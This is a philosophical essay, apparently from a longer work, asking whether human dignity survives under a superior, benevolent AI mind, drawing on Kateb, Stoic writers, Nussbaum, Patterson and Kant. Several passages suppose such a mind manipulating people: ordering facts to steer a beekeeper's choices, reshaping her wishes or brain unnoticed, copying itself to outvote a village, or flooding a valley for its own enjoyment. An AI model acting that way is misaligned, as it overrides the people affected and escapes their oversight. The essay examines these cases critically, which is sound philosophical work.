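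Aquinas, as Ombres explains, thought that an angel makes one irrevocable choice for or against God. A good angel therefore cannot turn bad, which gives people more security than they would have under a superior that merely happens to be kind. Sparrow would still object that people could not contest the angel's decisions. But in the Christian story, some angels, including one of the greatest, chose against God before their wills became fixed. The makers of a superior mind would need to know whether it had chosen good or bad before they let it guard anyone.

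The largest difference between such a mind and the angels is that humans would have made it. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that people who put a machine in God's place end up worshipping their own work. But having made the mind might also give people a claim on it. Humans, as God's image, fall infinitely short of the original, whereas a mind built from human language and knowledge would be a copy that had surpassed its original. Something similar happens in families when a daughter becomes far more capable than the parents who brought her up. The biblical command to honour father and mother still applies to her. She may have to take over her father's bank account when he can no longer manage it, but she would be wrong to stop asking him where he wants to live.

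## Dignity based on what only humans can do

Some secular writers have based species dignity, the standing of humanity as a whole, on the claim that only humans can think. People who believed in angels had to explain human dignity another way, because they held that angels think too. A superior mind threatens species dignity more directly than any other kind of dignity, because it may also have the ability that set humanity apart.

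### Status and stature

The political theorist George Kateb makes the strongest modern case for species dignity in *Human Dignity* (2011). In his view, the equal status of individuals and the stature of the species both depend on a contrast with animals, as Waldron's distinctive equality does. But equal status and stature can conflict. Kateb thinks that what once enhanced the species degraded the masses, and the pyramids might be an example. He also thinks that improving the lives of the masses now degrades the planet.

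Kateb bases human stature on the claim that people are only partly natural. They use language to make and remake a second world of laws, stories and money alongside the natural one. He infers that people are free, and creative in ways that go beyond adapting to their surroundings, so nobody can predict what they will do next. Beavers build much the same dams as they did a thousand years ago, while engineers have changed how they build theirs. He concludes that humanity is the highest species because it is the only one partly outside nature.

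This break with nature makes people nature's stewards. They can preserve some of it, learn the truth about the universe, and admire and wonder at it. Kateb thinks that if no mind knew about the earth and the stars, they "might as well not exist".

Kateb calls dignity an existential idea, not a moral one, because it concerns who people are rather than how much they suffer. Debes, who reviewed the book, explains that Kateb wants a value different in kind from moral value and grounds it in human uniqueness. The distinction helps Kateb answer utilitarians and other well-meaning critics, who are on people's side but think absolute rights serve them badly. A benevolent superior mind could easily be such a critic. If it moved the beekeeper out of her village and she was happier afterwards, Kateb could still say it had failed to recognise who she was.

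But Kateb's account of stewardship relies on an assumption that such a mind would overturn. He says human stewardship becomes tenable if we suppose, for the time being, that no other minds exist, or that they and we are inaccessible to each other. A superior mind that talked to people would break both conditions. It would know far more about the stars than they do, and might admire the stars too. Oddly, people would keep their stewardship if the mind never communicated with them, because the second condition would still hold.

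Language is a more immediate problem, because computers already use it. And if a being's rank depends on how far it stands outside nature, a machine might rank above humans, since it is entirely artificial. Kateb could reply that a machine isn't free, because physical causes determine everything it does. But philosophical naturalists, whom he opposes, say the same about the brain, so he would have to defend a view of human freedom that is at least as controversial as human dignity.

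### The uniqueness dilemma

Suppose that people have dignity because they can reason. If their dignity also requires that nothing else can reason, they would lose it once a machine could, even though they reason as well as before. If it doesn't require that, they would keep their dignity, but their uniqueness never contributed to it. The same dilemma arises for any other capacity that a machine might acquire.

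Both answers have some appeal in a simpler case. A woman is the only person on an island who can read, and her neighbours bring her their letters. When a schoolteacher arrives, the woman can still read, but fewer people come to her. Being the only reader had made her needed, and that was worth something. Kateb's stewardship has this kind of value, since humans are badly needed if no other species can appreciate the universe. But being needed is not the same as having dignity, and the woman had no less dignity after the teacher came.

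A superior mind would threaten Cicero's view less than Kateb's. Cicero places people above cattle because cattle care only for pleasure, while the human mind grows by learning and reflection. In *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that dignity for Cicero was both a characteristic, human rationality, and a requirement to live by it. A superior mind would change neither, and it would bring people no closer to cattle. In *On the Laws*, Cicero also says that humans share reason with the gods, and that this makes gods and humans members of one community. Kateb's theory does not include gods, so it depends more on human uniqueness.

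Someone might escape the dilemma by saying that people have dignity simply because they are human, which no machine can be. According to *Two or Three Concepts of Dignity* in the Jewish Review of Books, Peter Singer and some other animal rights theorists regard the idea of a specifically human dignity as speciesism, a prejudice in favour of one's own species. The charge becomes more serious once there is a superior mind. If belonging to a particular kind is enough to justify a higher standing, the superior mind can use the same argument to favour its own kind, and people who had used it to rank themselves above cattle would have little basis for objecting.

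### Experiments on human uniqueness

When a machine can do something human, people often point to something it can't do. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed this when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, and they designed an experiment in response. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes it. They listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using language, using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people supported the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

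About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Santoro and Monin report four such experiments, with nearly 5,000 participants in all. In one, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

The results only partly support the suspicion that people choose their grounds for dignity to exclude machines. Santoro and Monin had also expected participants to downgrade logic and language, but participants did not. Someone who had always valued love and was reminded of it by the article would have given the same answers as someone who felt threatened. The ratings also don't measure dignity, since one can think a sense of humour is essential to being human without thinking that humourless people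 have less dignity. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened.

A later paper, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025), did find downgrading. In three experiments with 920 participants, people who saw robots as high in agency came to think agency less important to being human. Agency here means the capacity to think and act, including self-control. The proposed cause is distinctiveness threat, the worry that one's own group no longer stands out. Santoro and Monin's result may differ because their participants read about AI in general rather than about robots with more or less agency. If the later finding holds up, it matters more to the question of a superior mind, because people might stop caring about their own agency just as something more capable offered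 to make decisions for them.

How people see one another may also depend on how far a machine surpasses them. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who see a humanlike mind in a machine with social and emotional abilities judge actual people to be less human, and may treat them worse. In one experiment, as PsyPost reports, a dancing robot had this effect when its other abilities were about as good as a person's. When the experimenters said that it had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision, participants instead saw people as more human than before. A mind far above people might therefore harm their opinion of one another less than a machine that closely resembled them. But the robot's superiority was in its vision, and it isn't clear that people would still see one another as more human if a machine governed them or had better judgement.

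Some people defend human uniqueness even when only a label distinguishes human work from AI work. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments, with 1,708 participants, in which people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. The effect was stronger among people who believed only humans are creative. Young people may hold a lower opinion of humanity for reasons other than AI. Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 adolescents aged 13 to 19 and found that the older ones credited humans with less agency and less capacity to feel, but a survey at a single time can't establish whether AI contributed.

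### Other grounds for human uniqueness

A trait isn't a bad basis for human dignity just because people have a motive for choosing it. A fairer test is whether anyone had reason to value the trait before machines threatened the old basis, and whether they would still value it if a machine had it too.

The body does badly on this test as a way to distinguish humans. In USC Dornsife's *What It Means to Be Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentator named Thompson argues that true thinking is biological, and that AI cannot feel because feeling is based on hormones such as dopamine. Cattle have dopamine too, so nobody would have used it to explain why people surpass cattle. The argument seems to appeal to people because machines lack hormones. A better reason the body matters is that a creature with one can be hungry or in pain, but this is also true of cattle. An expert in Imagining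 the Digital Future's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* fears an uglier version, in which people stop prizing knowledge and treat physical feats and violence as the core of humanity.

Mortality is a strange basis for human dignity, given that medieval theologians based dignity partly on the immortality of the soul. Blaise Pascal's argument for human nobility doesn't support it, because he based that nobility on knowledge. He wrote in the seventeenth century that if the universe crushed a man, the man would still be nobler than the universe, because he knows that he is dying and the universe knows nothing. This comparison works only against a mindless superior, since a superior mind that crushed someone would know what it was doing.

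Moral choice is a much better candidate. Kant thought that people have dignity because they are capable of reason and moral agency, and he was not trying to exclude machines. Pascal, who had built a calculator in the 1640s, remarked that what it did came closer to thought than anything animals do, but that it did nothing to make us say it has a will, as we say of animals. A benevolent superior mind, however, could presumably choose what is right. Anyone who picked moral choice on its merits could keep it and accept that such a mind has dignity too. Only those who picked it to exclude machines would have to look for something else.

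Humanity's history is a safer basis for claiming that humans are unique, because no machine could acquire it. People also valued history long before computers. A widow, for example, values her husband's watch more than an identical one from a shop. But earthworms have a unique history too, and so would the superior mind. A shared past can make people irreplaceable to those who already care about them, but it gives a stranger no reason to care about them.

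People could also take pride in having made the machine. This is more than an excuse invented after the fact, because building a mind greater than one's own is extraordinary, and nothing the mind does later can undo that. In Kateb's terms, however, it would raise the stature of the species more than the status of individuals. The beekeeper designed no part of the mind, although it may have learned something from what she once wrote online about swarming. If machines go on to design better machines, even the engineers' share of the credit will shrink with each generation.

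### What mathematicians want

Mathematicians faced a small version of this problem in September 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced that some ten thousand AI agents had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Three days later Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They also wrote that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

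The medallists may have said mathematics is about understanding because machines could now solve the problems. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) gives this suspicion some support. One respondent, M. Levent Doğan, agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but observes that universities and journals have always rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems yet lack something deeper.

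Some three decades before language models, the mathematician Bill Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, as Grant Sanderson (2026) points out in *If math is more than proof*. Understanding was therefore an ideal in mathematics before AI became a threat, even if mathematicians have not always rewarded it. Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which let readers see how they might have thought of an idea themselves.

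Not all mathematicians rank understanding first, either. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that some mainly want to understand, while others, including himself, are drawn more to solving problems. He had described this spectrum 25 years earlier, so he didn't invent it for the occasion. A machine that solves the problems first takes away more of what mathematicians like him wanted than it does for those who mainly want to understand.

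Yet Gowers also tells a story that supports the medallists. At about eleven he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he began listing the gaps between successive cubes. The gaps between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are always 6. He found that something similar happens with every higher power. When a teacher later covered the subject, Gowers understood it much better because he had played with it.

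A machine could have given the boy a proof that afternoon, but he would still have had to understand the gaps himself. Understanding is therefore a good that avoids the uniqueness dilemma. It is not unique to humans, and people would have no less of it if a machine understood more, but nobody can understand something for someone else. Exercise is similar, since a person does not get fitter when a robot exercises in their place.

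Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, the other respondent in Proofs and Prompts, calls understanding in some sense a luxury. He argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that nobody mourns the skill sailors once needed to find their longitude. But sailors wanted to know where they were, and they can now get that from satellites. A person who wants to know why a theorem is true doesn't find out when a machine confirms that it is. This is a reason to value understanding proofs, but such understanding can't be what gives people dignity, because most people have never understood a difficult proof.

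### A mind without humanity

In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026) draws a more radical conclusion from the same events. He distinguishes a demonstration, which shows someone why a theorem is true, from a certificate, which only makes it certain. OpenAI published 616,000 lines of computer-checked proof with a 166-page paper, and when he wrote, Gamburd knew of no one who had read the whole paper. He predicts proofs that no human could follow in a lifetime. He argues that mathematicians who accept such proofs will hold truths on authority, as medieval believers accepted articles of faith from a clergy whose language they could not read.

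But Gamburd denies that this authority would stand above people as God did. He says it is "not a higher mind", and ultimately not a mind at all in the usual sense. He calls it "subhuman superintelligence", taking "sub-human" from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who wrote in 1938 that *humanitas* can mean either a value, in contrast with what is less than human, or a limitation, in contrast with what is more. The machine reckons faster than any person and so escapes the limitation, but Gamburd thinks it also lacks the value. He writes that people could petition God, as a judge, for reasons, whereas the machine can only dictate.

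If Gamburd is right, the argument from rank fails at its third premise, because the machine would not have a higher rank than people. People might still have to obey it, and the beekeeper would take no comfort in being ordered out of her home by something of lower rank. Gamburd's evidence is also too weak to support his conclusion. If nobody has read a proof, then people don't understand it, but the machine that produced it still might. People may also understand more than he suggests, since he mentions that Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the same problem with machine assistance, explained his main ideas to Tao in half an hour by phone.

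Panofsky defined *humanitas* by respect for moral values and a blend of learning and urbanity, so the concept was not chosen to exclude machines. He used it chiefly to distinguish cultured people from barbarians and vulgarians, who in his view belong to the human species but don't deserve to be called human. *Humanitas* would therefore be a poor basis for equal dignity, because an uneducated shepherd would have less of it than a professor, and a courteous, well-read machine that kept its promises might have more than either.

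### Beings with a higher standing

If the machine is a mind after all, it might matter more than people do. Most philosophers think nothing has higher moral standing than a human being, which is why they often call human standing "full". Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026) describes three ways something could have higher standing than that.

A being might have much more of whatever gives people standing, such as pleasure, rationality or the capacity to flourish. But Schwitzgebel notes that we don't give more weight to people who feel greater joy and misery than their even-tempered neighbours. Plausibly, everyone above some threshold counts equally, as in Waldron's account of range properties, and then a superhuman being would be our equal. Even so, it might have so much more that it differed from us in kind. Or its interests might weigh more in practice, just as utilitarians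 save a person before a mouse even though they count equal pleasures equally. On that view, a mind that enjoyed one afternoon more than a village enjoys a century could be justified in flooding the village's valley to make itself a lake.

Another being might have a capacity, which Schwitzgebel calls Z, that people can't conceive of, just as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. He argues that anyone who thinks moral standing has several sources has no clear reason to suppose that humans possess them all. This weakens the beekeeper's demand that the mind name the further ability that would make her objections count for less. The mind might have a true answer that she could never understand or tell from a lie. She could reasonably refuse to give way on that basis, but her refusal wouldn't prove that Z doesn't exist.

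The last possibility requires no superior capacity. An AI that could split into a hundred copies and merge again would not be a definite number of persons, so "one person, one vote" would no longer settle how much it counts. If the flood plan went to a vote, the AI could copy itself the night before and outnumber the village, while still maintaining that everyone was equal.

None of these possibilities would make a human life worth less than it is now. A frog's interests presumably matter as much as they did before humans evolved, but people now override them whenever they want to drain a pond. Similarly, people could keep their inner worth under a being of higher standing, yet that worth might have little effect on what happened when their interests conflicted with that being's.

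Bostrom distinguishes human dignity, the supposed ground of people's full moral status, from social status and from what he calls dignity as a quality. Dignity as a quality is an excellence, similar to a person's bearing, that comes in degrees and that more capable beings could share with people. Following the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, Bostrom associates it with composure, distance and a quiet power of self-assertion. Kolnai found it in cats, bulls and elephants, and even in the plateau of Old Castile. Bostrom suggests that it could become more important in a posthuman world.

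A superior mind might have more of this quality than anyone, but that would not make a cat any less dignified. Living under such a mind might do more harm to people's dignity. Kolnai also associates dignity with being beyond the reach of corrupting interference, which people could hardly claim if the mind could alter their surroundings or moods at will. Bostrom asks whether composure reflects as well on someone who gets it from an antidepressant, and thinks this depends partly on whether she chose the drug and sees its effects as part of herself. The same would apply to people whom a superior mind kept calm.

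Robert Fuller, a former college president known for criticising abuses of rank, thinks people can give up preeminence without giving up dignity. He imagines that humans order intelligent robots to design even smarter ones, and that the robots refuse to work as slaves. Most owners respond harshly, but one group grants its robots full and equal selfhood, partly because it expects better work from them. The freed robots build successors that end human supremacy but adopt a principle of universal dignity and keep "an honored place" for humanity.

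Fuller doesn't rely on any ability that only humans have. He hopes that robots will include people in their circle of dignity if people have included them first, though he says only that they "might". An honoured place could be like that of a retired professor, who still takes part in seminars although her former students have surpassed her, or like that of a giant panda, which receives excellent care and many visitors. Kindness to the first robots might persuade their successors to honour people, but it would not by itself give people any say in which place they got.

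## The Stoic worth of the enslaved

Anyone who gives people an honoured place, as Fuller hopes intelligent robots will, can later take it away. The Stoics, a school of philosophers that began in Athens around 300 BC, believed that nobody can take away or damage what matters most in another person, even if that person is a slave. If they were right, a superior mind could govern people, or even own them, without lowering their worth.

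Among the Roman Stoics, Seneca, a senator who advised the emperor Nero, owned slaves, and Epictetus had been a slave himself. In the *Discourses*, Epictetus tells a tyrant who threatens him with chains that the man can fetter his leg, but that not even Zeus can overpower his will.

### Fellow slaves

In *On Master and Slave*, a letter to his friend Lucilius, Seneca describes a rich man's dinner. Slaves stand hungry around the table all night, and any who whisper, cough or sneeze get a beating. One of them carves game birds beautifully and does nothing else with his life. Seneca advises Lucilius to talk to his slaves, eat with some of them and earn their respect without frightening them. He calls slaves friends and fellow slaves, because Fortune has the same power over their masters. He had seen the former master of a slave named Callistus waiting outside Callistus's door. The master had sold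 him off with a batch of worthless slaves, but Callistus had since become powerful and refused to let him in.

Epictetus tells a similar story about Epaphroditus, Nero's freedman, who had been Epictetus's master. Epaphroditus asked a man how he had offended the emperor, and the man answered, "If I choose to tell anything, I will tell your master."

Seneca sums up his advice in the rule "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." A superior mind might follow this rule if it expected to meet, or build, a mind greater than itself. Seneca would need another argument to persuade a mind that was sure it would never have a superior. He also reminds Lucilius that a slave comes from the same stock as his master, and breathes, lives and dies as his master does. This argument is weaker when applied to a machine, which does not breathe and need not die.

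Seneca makes a better argument for this purpose in *On Benefits*. Some earlier writers had doubted that a slave could do his master a favour, since a slave only obeys orders. Seneca replies that if obedience rules out favours, no subject can do one for his king and no soldier for his general. He gives examples of slaves who did far more than anyone had ordered. At a dinner in the reign of Tiberius, when informers were common, a drunken guest named Paulus picked up a chamber pot while wearing a ring with the emperor's portrait. An informer called on the other guests to witness the insult to the emperor. But Paulus's slave had already slipped the ring off his master's finger, and showed it on his own hand.

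Seneca concludes that a master buys only the slave's body, since the "inward part cannot be transferred as a chattel". The slave's good deeds come from this part, and they put the master in the slave's debt. A superior mind might never need anyone's help, so people would find it hard to put it in their debt. But Seneca judges a favour by its intention, so the beekeeper's well-meant warning about a weak embankment would still count as one, even if the mind had already noticed the weakness.

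### The argument

The Stoic reasoning has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Only virtue is good, and only vice is bad.
2. Virtue consists in using one's own judgement well.
3. No master controls a slave's judgement.
4. So no master can lower a slave's worth.

Epictetus uses "judgement" to mean the power to examine what he calls appearances. Exile may appear terrible to someone, but he can ask whether it really is and refuse to believe that it is. Epictetus thinks that the gods have given people control over only this power, and not even over their own bodies. His model is Agrippinus, who heard that the Senate was trying him and went off to exercise and take his cold bath. When he learned that he had been banished but could keep his property, he suggested stopping for dinner at Aricia, a town on the road out of Rome.

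If a person's worth is their virtue, some people are worth more than others, and Seneca does choose which slaves to invite to dinner by their character. Equal worth has to come instead from the capacity for virtue. In *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements* (2008), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum reports that the Stoics regarded this capacity as a portion of the divine and thought it gave everyone boundless worth, an idea that influenced Kant. Dignity was therefore as possible for the slave Epictetus as for the emperor Marcus Aurelius, according to the introduction to the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008).

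This looks like pure inner worth. In *The Cosmopolitan Tradition*, Nussbaum calls it non-hierarchical and objects to scholars who trace the whole history of dignity to ideas of rank. She is right that the Stoics did not base worth on social rank, but they often described it as a kind of noble birth. Epictetus says that a man adopted by Caesar would be unbearably conceited, yet everyone is a child of Zeus. Seneca tells people with slaves among their ancestors to look further back, where "a noble origin awaits" them. This is close to the levelling up that Waldron describes, except that for the Stoics everyone has always held the high rank.

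The Stoics also placed people above animals. In *What is the nature (ἡ οὐσία) of the Good*, Epictetus says that an ass uses appearances to find its way but cannot understand its use of them. If it could, he thinks, it would be our equal and so would no longer carry our loads. This understanding is a threshold, like Waldron's range property, so the arrival of a superior mind would not lower anyone's worth. The mind would not necessarily be more virtuous than people, either. According to Plutarch, the early Stoic Chrysippus held that Zeus is no more virtuous than a wise man. But the Stoics thought that wise men were extremely rare, so in practice such a mind might be more virtuous than everyone.

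Few people now accept the Stoic view that only virtue is good. Nussbaum recalls a father in Cicero who hears that his child has died and calmly answers that he already knew his child was mortal. But the argument about slaves requires only the weaker claim that a person's worth depends on virtue, or on the capacity for it, while health, freedom and children can be good in other ways. A slave whose master sells her son would then keep all her worth and still suffer a terrible loss. Nussbaum suggests that the Stoics did not say this because they disliked portraying a good person as a helpless victim. She compares them with disability activists who refuse to call a disability a deprivation.

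Character depends more on circumstances than the Stoics suggest when they say that virtue depends on one's own judgement. As Nussbaum points out, people need love, food and education before they can judge well. Seneca partly admits this when he says that slaves pick up slavish qualities from low company and lose them by mixing with better-bred people.

### Living under Zeus

The Stoics believed they already lived under a far wiser ruler, Zeus, and they called following him freedom. Epictetus compares the wise person to a traveller who waits to join an ambassador's party because the road is full of robbers. Zeus is the safest companion, and people join him by wanting whatever he wants, even a fever. Epictetus also says people should treat their bodies like a loaded ass. If a soldier requisitions it, the owner should let it go, because if he resists he will be beaten and lose it anyway.

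A Stoic beekeeper would leave her village if the superior mind told her to, much as she would if the river rose. But she would refuse to denounce her neighbours falsely, because lying, unlike losing her house, would make her a worse person.

Epictetus also gives a reason to accept a superior mind as a master. When pirates captured the philosopher Diogenes and sold him, he at once began telling his buyer how to dress and how to bring up his children. Epictetus sees nothing odd in this, because he thinks whoever knows how to live should be master of people who don't, just as the man who can steer is master of a ship. By this standard, a mind that knew how people should live would have a claim to rule them, even if nobody had elected it.

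But Epictetus says that Zeus hands each person over to that person's own care, like an orphan to a guardian, because he has "no one fitter" for the job. A superior mind that was a better guardian than the person could not honestly say this. It would have to either refrain from using its ability or manage people's judgement for them, which is the one task that Zeus delegates.

Epictetus makes his own version of the complaint about pets when he says that the more comfortably tame lions live, the more slavish they are, and asks what lion with reason would want such a life. A lion in a comfortable cage loses nearly everything because its nature is to roam, but human nature is to judge, so on his view well-fed people need not be pets as long as they keep judging for themselves. Diogenes did so when Alexander the Great offered him anything he wanted and he asked Alexander to get out of his light.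 Giving the same answer to someone offering a cure for cancer would take more self-command.

### Freedom on the throne and in fetters

In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), Hegel describes the Stoic as free "on the throne as well as in fetters", because he has withdrawn from action and suffering into thought. Hegel objects that this is "merely the notion of freedom, not living freedom itself". He adds that Stoicism could become a general outlook only in an age of universal fear and bondage, which suggests that people turn to it when they cannot have living freedom.

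Hegel also complains that Stoicism has no content. When someone asks a Stoic what is good, he answers that it is whatever is reasonable, and Hegel finds such talk uplifting at first but soon tedious. He thinks even a bondsman gains something more solid from his work, because the bondsman sees his own mind in the things he shapes. If a superior mind did all the useful work, people would lose this too.

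The example of Epictetus's hero Helvidius Priscus is a good answer to both complaints. When the emperor Vespasian told him to stay away from the Senate, Helvidius replied that the emperor could expel him, but that he had to attend as long as he was a senator. Vespasian then said he could come if he kept quiet, and Helvidius said he would have to give his opinion if anyone asked for it. He added that it was the emperor's part to kill and his own to die without fear. Vespasian eventually had him killed. Helvidius's conduct was hardly lifeless, and he knew what was reasonable for him to do because he knew his duties as a senator.

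The reply works less well under a superior mind. Helvidius could defy Vespasian because he belonged to the Senate. If the mind made all the large decisions, people might have no public office from which to speak. As parents and neighbours they would still have plenty to be reasonable about, but Hegel's complaint would be true of their public life.

### What slavery does to a slave

Nussbaum presents the Stoics with a dilemma. If a slave's soul is always free, it is hard to see what is wrong with slavery, and the Stoics accepted it. Yet they also said that respect for human dignity forbids a master to beat slaves or use them for sex. Nussbaum asks why a master should refrain if these acts touch only the body and the body doesn't matter.

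One Stoic answer is that the master harms himself. Epictetus says that human beings are by nature gentle and sociable, so a man who puts his slave in chains makes himself into something worse. This gives the master a reason to stop, but the slave still has no grounds for complaint. Seneca does better by arguing that a slave who can be wronged can also confer a benefit, and he points out that Rome had an official who heard slaves' complaints about their masters' cruelty, lust and stinginess with food. Masters also owed their slaves food and clothing, and Seneca praises his ancestors for treating a household as a small commonwealth in which slaves could hold honours and give judgment.

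The Stoics could add that people can act unjustly over things that are not good in themselves. Players who bet matchsticks can still cheat one another. Similarly, justice can govern how food and bodily safety are distributed even if only virtue is truly good. This removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why slavery is such a grave wrong, since nobody thinks cheating someone of matchsticks is a grave wrong. Seneca never treated slavery as that grave a wrong. He declined to discuss the larger question of how Romans treated slaves, and in his letter he asked masters to be kinder without asking anyone to give slavery up.

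Nussbaum answers that someone can violate dignity without removing or even damaging it. A rapist does not reduce a woman's worth, but he treats her in a way that is wrong because of that worth. An unjust jailer similarly wrongs a prisoner, who keeps his capacities but has no opportunity to use them. On this view, worth is inalienable, as the Stoics held, but they were wrong to infer that a person who has it needs nothing else.

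The sociologist Orlando Patterson (1982), in *Slavery and Social Death*, describes what slaves lacked. He studied slavery across the world and checked his generalisations against a standard sample of 186 societies. First Things' *Un-Peculiar Institution* quotes his definition of slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natal alienation means that a slave has no recognised claims on parents, children or ancestors. Dishonour is a relation between people, in which the master raises his own honour by holding others in contempt. Slaves keep their inner worth despite all this, but nobody has to acknowledge it. Lucilius may dine with his slaves and value their characters, but he can still sell them away from their children.

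Being dishonoured by others doesn't determine how slaves see themselves. *Social Death and Rastafari Reason* accuses Patterson of denying Rastafari, the Jamaican religious movement, its own reasoning when he evaluated it. The Stoics would agree that dishonoured people still think. Patterson might agree too, since he writes that the people most deprived of freedom were among those most aware of it.

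By Patterson's definition, people under a benevolent superior mind would not be slaves. The beekeeper would keep her family, her name and her neighbours' respect, and the mind would gain no honour by lowering hers. But one element of the definition would remain, the mind's absolute power over her. *The Unfree*, Commentary's review of Patterson, observes that a master may disguise his absolute power over a slave, but he can always use it. The same is true of the owner's power over Sparrow's dog.

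### A master who can reach the judgement

Roman masters could influence what their slaves believed, though they could not order them to believe something. Patterson counts influence as one side of power, alongside force and authority, and describes it as the ability to persuade someone to see his own interests differently. Long dependence can have a similar effect. Epictetus imagines a freed slave who has to find his own supper, remembers that someone else used to clothe, feed and nurse him, and wishes he were a slave again.

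The Stoics would reply that influence is not control. A master can make freedom look frightening, but the slave still decides whether to believe that it is. Epictetus argues that no one can make a person assent to what is false. He is right if the person can see that it is false, but a competent liar makes it look true. Romans lied to their slaves too, but a slave could compare his master's story with what the cook had heard in the market. The beekeeper might get almost all her news through the superior mind. It could make her want to leave without lying, by working out which facts to tell her and in what order.

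A superior mind might also act on her brain directly. The Stoics disagreed about whether the body could affect virtue. According to the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, Chrysippus thought drunkenness or melancholy could destroy it, while his teacher Cleanthes thought nothing could. If wine can destroy virtue, a superior mind presumably can too. It would then have a power over people that Epictetus denied to Zeus and Aquinas denied to angels.

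A benevolent mind might want to use this power to make people better, for example by making the beekeeper braver and more just. The Stoics considered virtue the only good, but they understood it as the use of one's own judgement, and Seneca says that each man acquires his character for himself. The beekeeper's new courage would be her own if the mind taught her with reasons she could check, but not if she simply woke up brave, because the mind would then have done the judging for her.

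Nussbaum's distinction between violating dignity and removing it applies here too. She takes the image of forced conversion as "soul rape" from Roger Williams, a seventeenth-century defender of religious liberty. Such force violates the conscience but does not remove its worth. A mind that bypassed the beekeeper's judgement once would violate her dignity in this sense. If it did so all the time, she would still act on appearances but no longer examine them, like Epictetus's ass, and so would lose worth by the Stoics' own standard. The loss would also be non-comparative, because it would result from what the mind had done to her and not from how far its abilities exceeded hers.

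Epictetus defines a free person as one who lives as he wishes, and he tells people to become free by fitting their wishes to the will of Zeus. The superior mind could fit the beekeeper's wishes to its own will, and she might never notice. She would wake up one morning wanting to leave the village, load her hives onto a cart and go. Epictetus says that groans and complaints reveal a slave, even one in a consul's robes, but she would not groan or complain.

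## Kant on worth beyond price and on elevated position

The Stoics based a person's worth on the use of judgement, which a powerful enough mind could take over. Immanuel Kant based it on the capacity to act on moral laws that people give themselves. He is usually cited for the view that dignity is an inner worth, but at least one scholar thinks he meant an elevated position. Kant also wrote more than most philosophers about minds superior to our own.

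### Price and dignity

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant writes that everything in an ideal moral community has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent, and a dignity if it is above all price and has no equivalent. A ferry company that loses a passenger's suitcase can replace it by buying her a new one. If the company drowns her child, it may owe her money, but no sum of money and no other child could replace the one she lost. For Kant, the child would have no equivalent even if nobody grieved the death.

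Kant says that skill and hard work have a market price because they serve people's needs. Wit and a lively imagination have an affective price, because people enjoy them without needing them. Keeping promises and being kind on principle have inner worth. Suppose a man promises his dying sister that he will visit her son every Sunday, then pays a charming actor to go instead. The boy may enjoy himself more, but the actor's visits can't substitute for keeping the promise.

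A superior mind could replace much of what people can do. It would lower the market price of an engineer's skill, and perhaps the affective price of a comedian's wit, but it could not be honest on anyone else's behalf. Kant compares a good will to a jewel that would shine by itself even if a "stepmotherly nature" left its owner unable to achieve anything. People who became useless would therefore keep all of what he calls dignity.

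Kant writes that only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. By "humanity" he means rational nature, which other beings may share. Most readers take him to mean that the capacity for morality is enough for dignity, so that a swindler has it too. He grounds this dignity in autonomy, the idea that people are bound only by laws that come from their own reason and are the same for everyone.

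### Inner worth or elevation

On the usual reading of Kant, people must respect one another because every human being has an absolute inner worth. Sensen (2009), in *Kant's Conception of Human Dignity*, argues that scholars have based this reading on a few passages of the *Groundwork*. Looking at all Kant's uses of the word "dignity", he concludes that it means being raised above something else. The things being compared depend on the context. A monarch's dignity is his position over his subjects, and the dignity of humanity is a prerogative over the rest of nature, which people have because they are free. Sensen thinks that in the passage about price, Kant is raising morality above everything else that might determine the will, because only morality should be valued unconditionally.

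Sensen places Kant in an older tradition, which he finds in Cicero, Pope Leo the Great and Pico. Bacin reports that Sensen gives this tradition four features. Dignity is a higher rank, not a special kind of property. It has two stages, having an ability and developing it properly. It leads to duties rather than rights, and these are mainly duties to oneself. The heir to a great house might have grown up with a similar idea. His birth placed him above others, and he owed it first to himself to live up to that position.

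For Sensen, the moral law commands respect for people, and saying that they have dignity means that they have the importance this command gives them. This reverses the usual explanation, that people deserve respect because they have worth. He can cite Kant's statement that nothing has a worth except the one the law determines for it.

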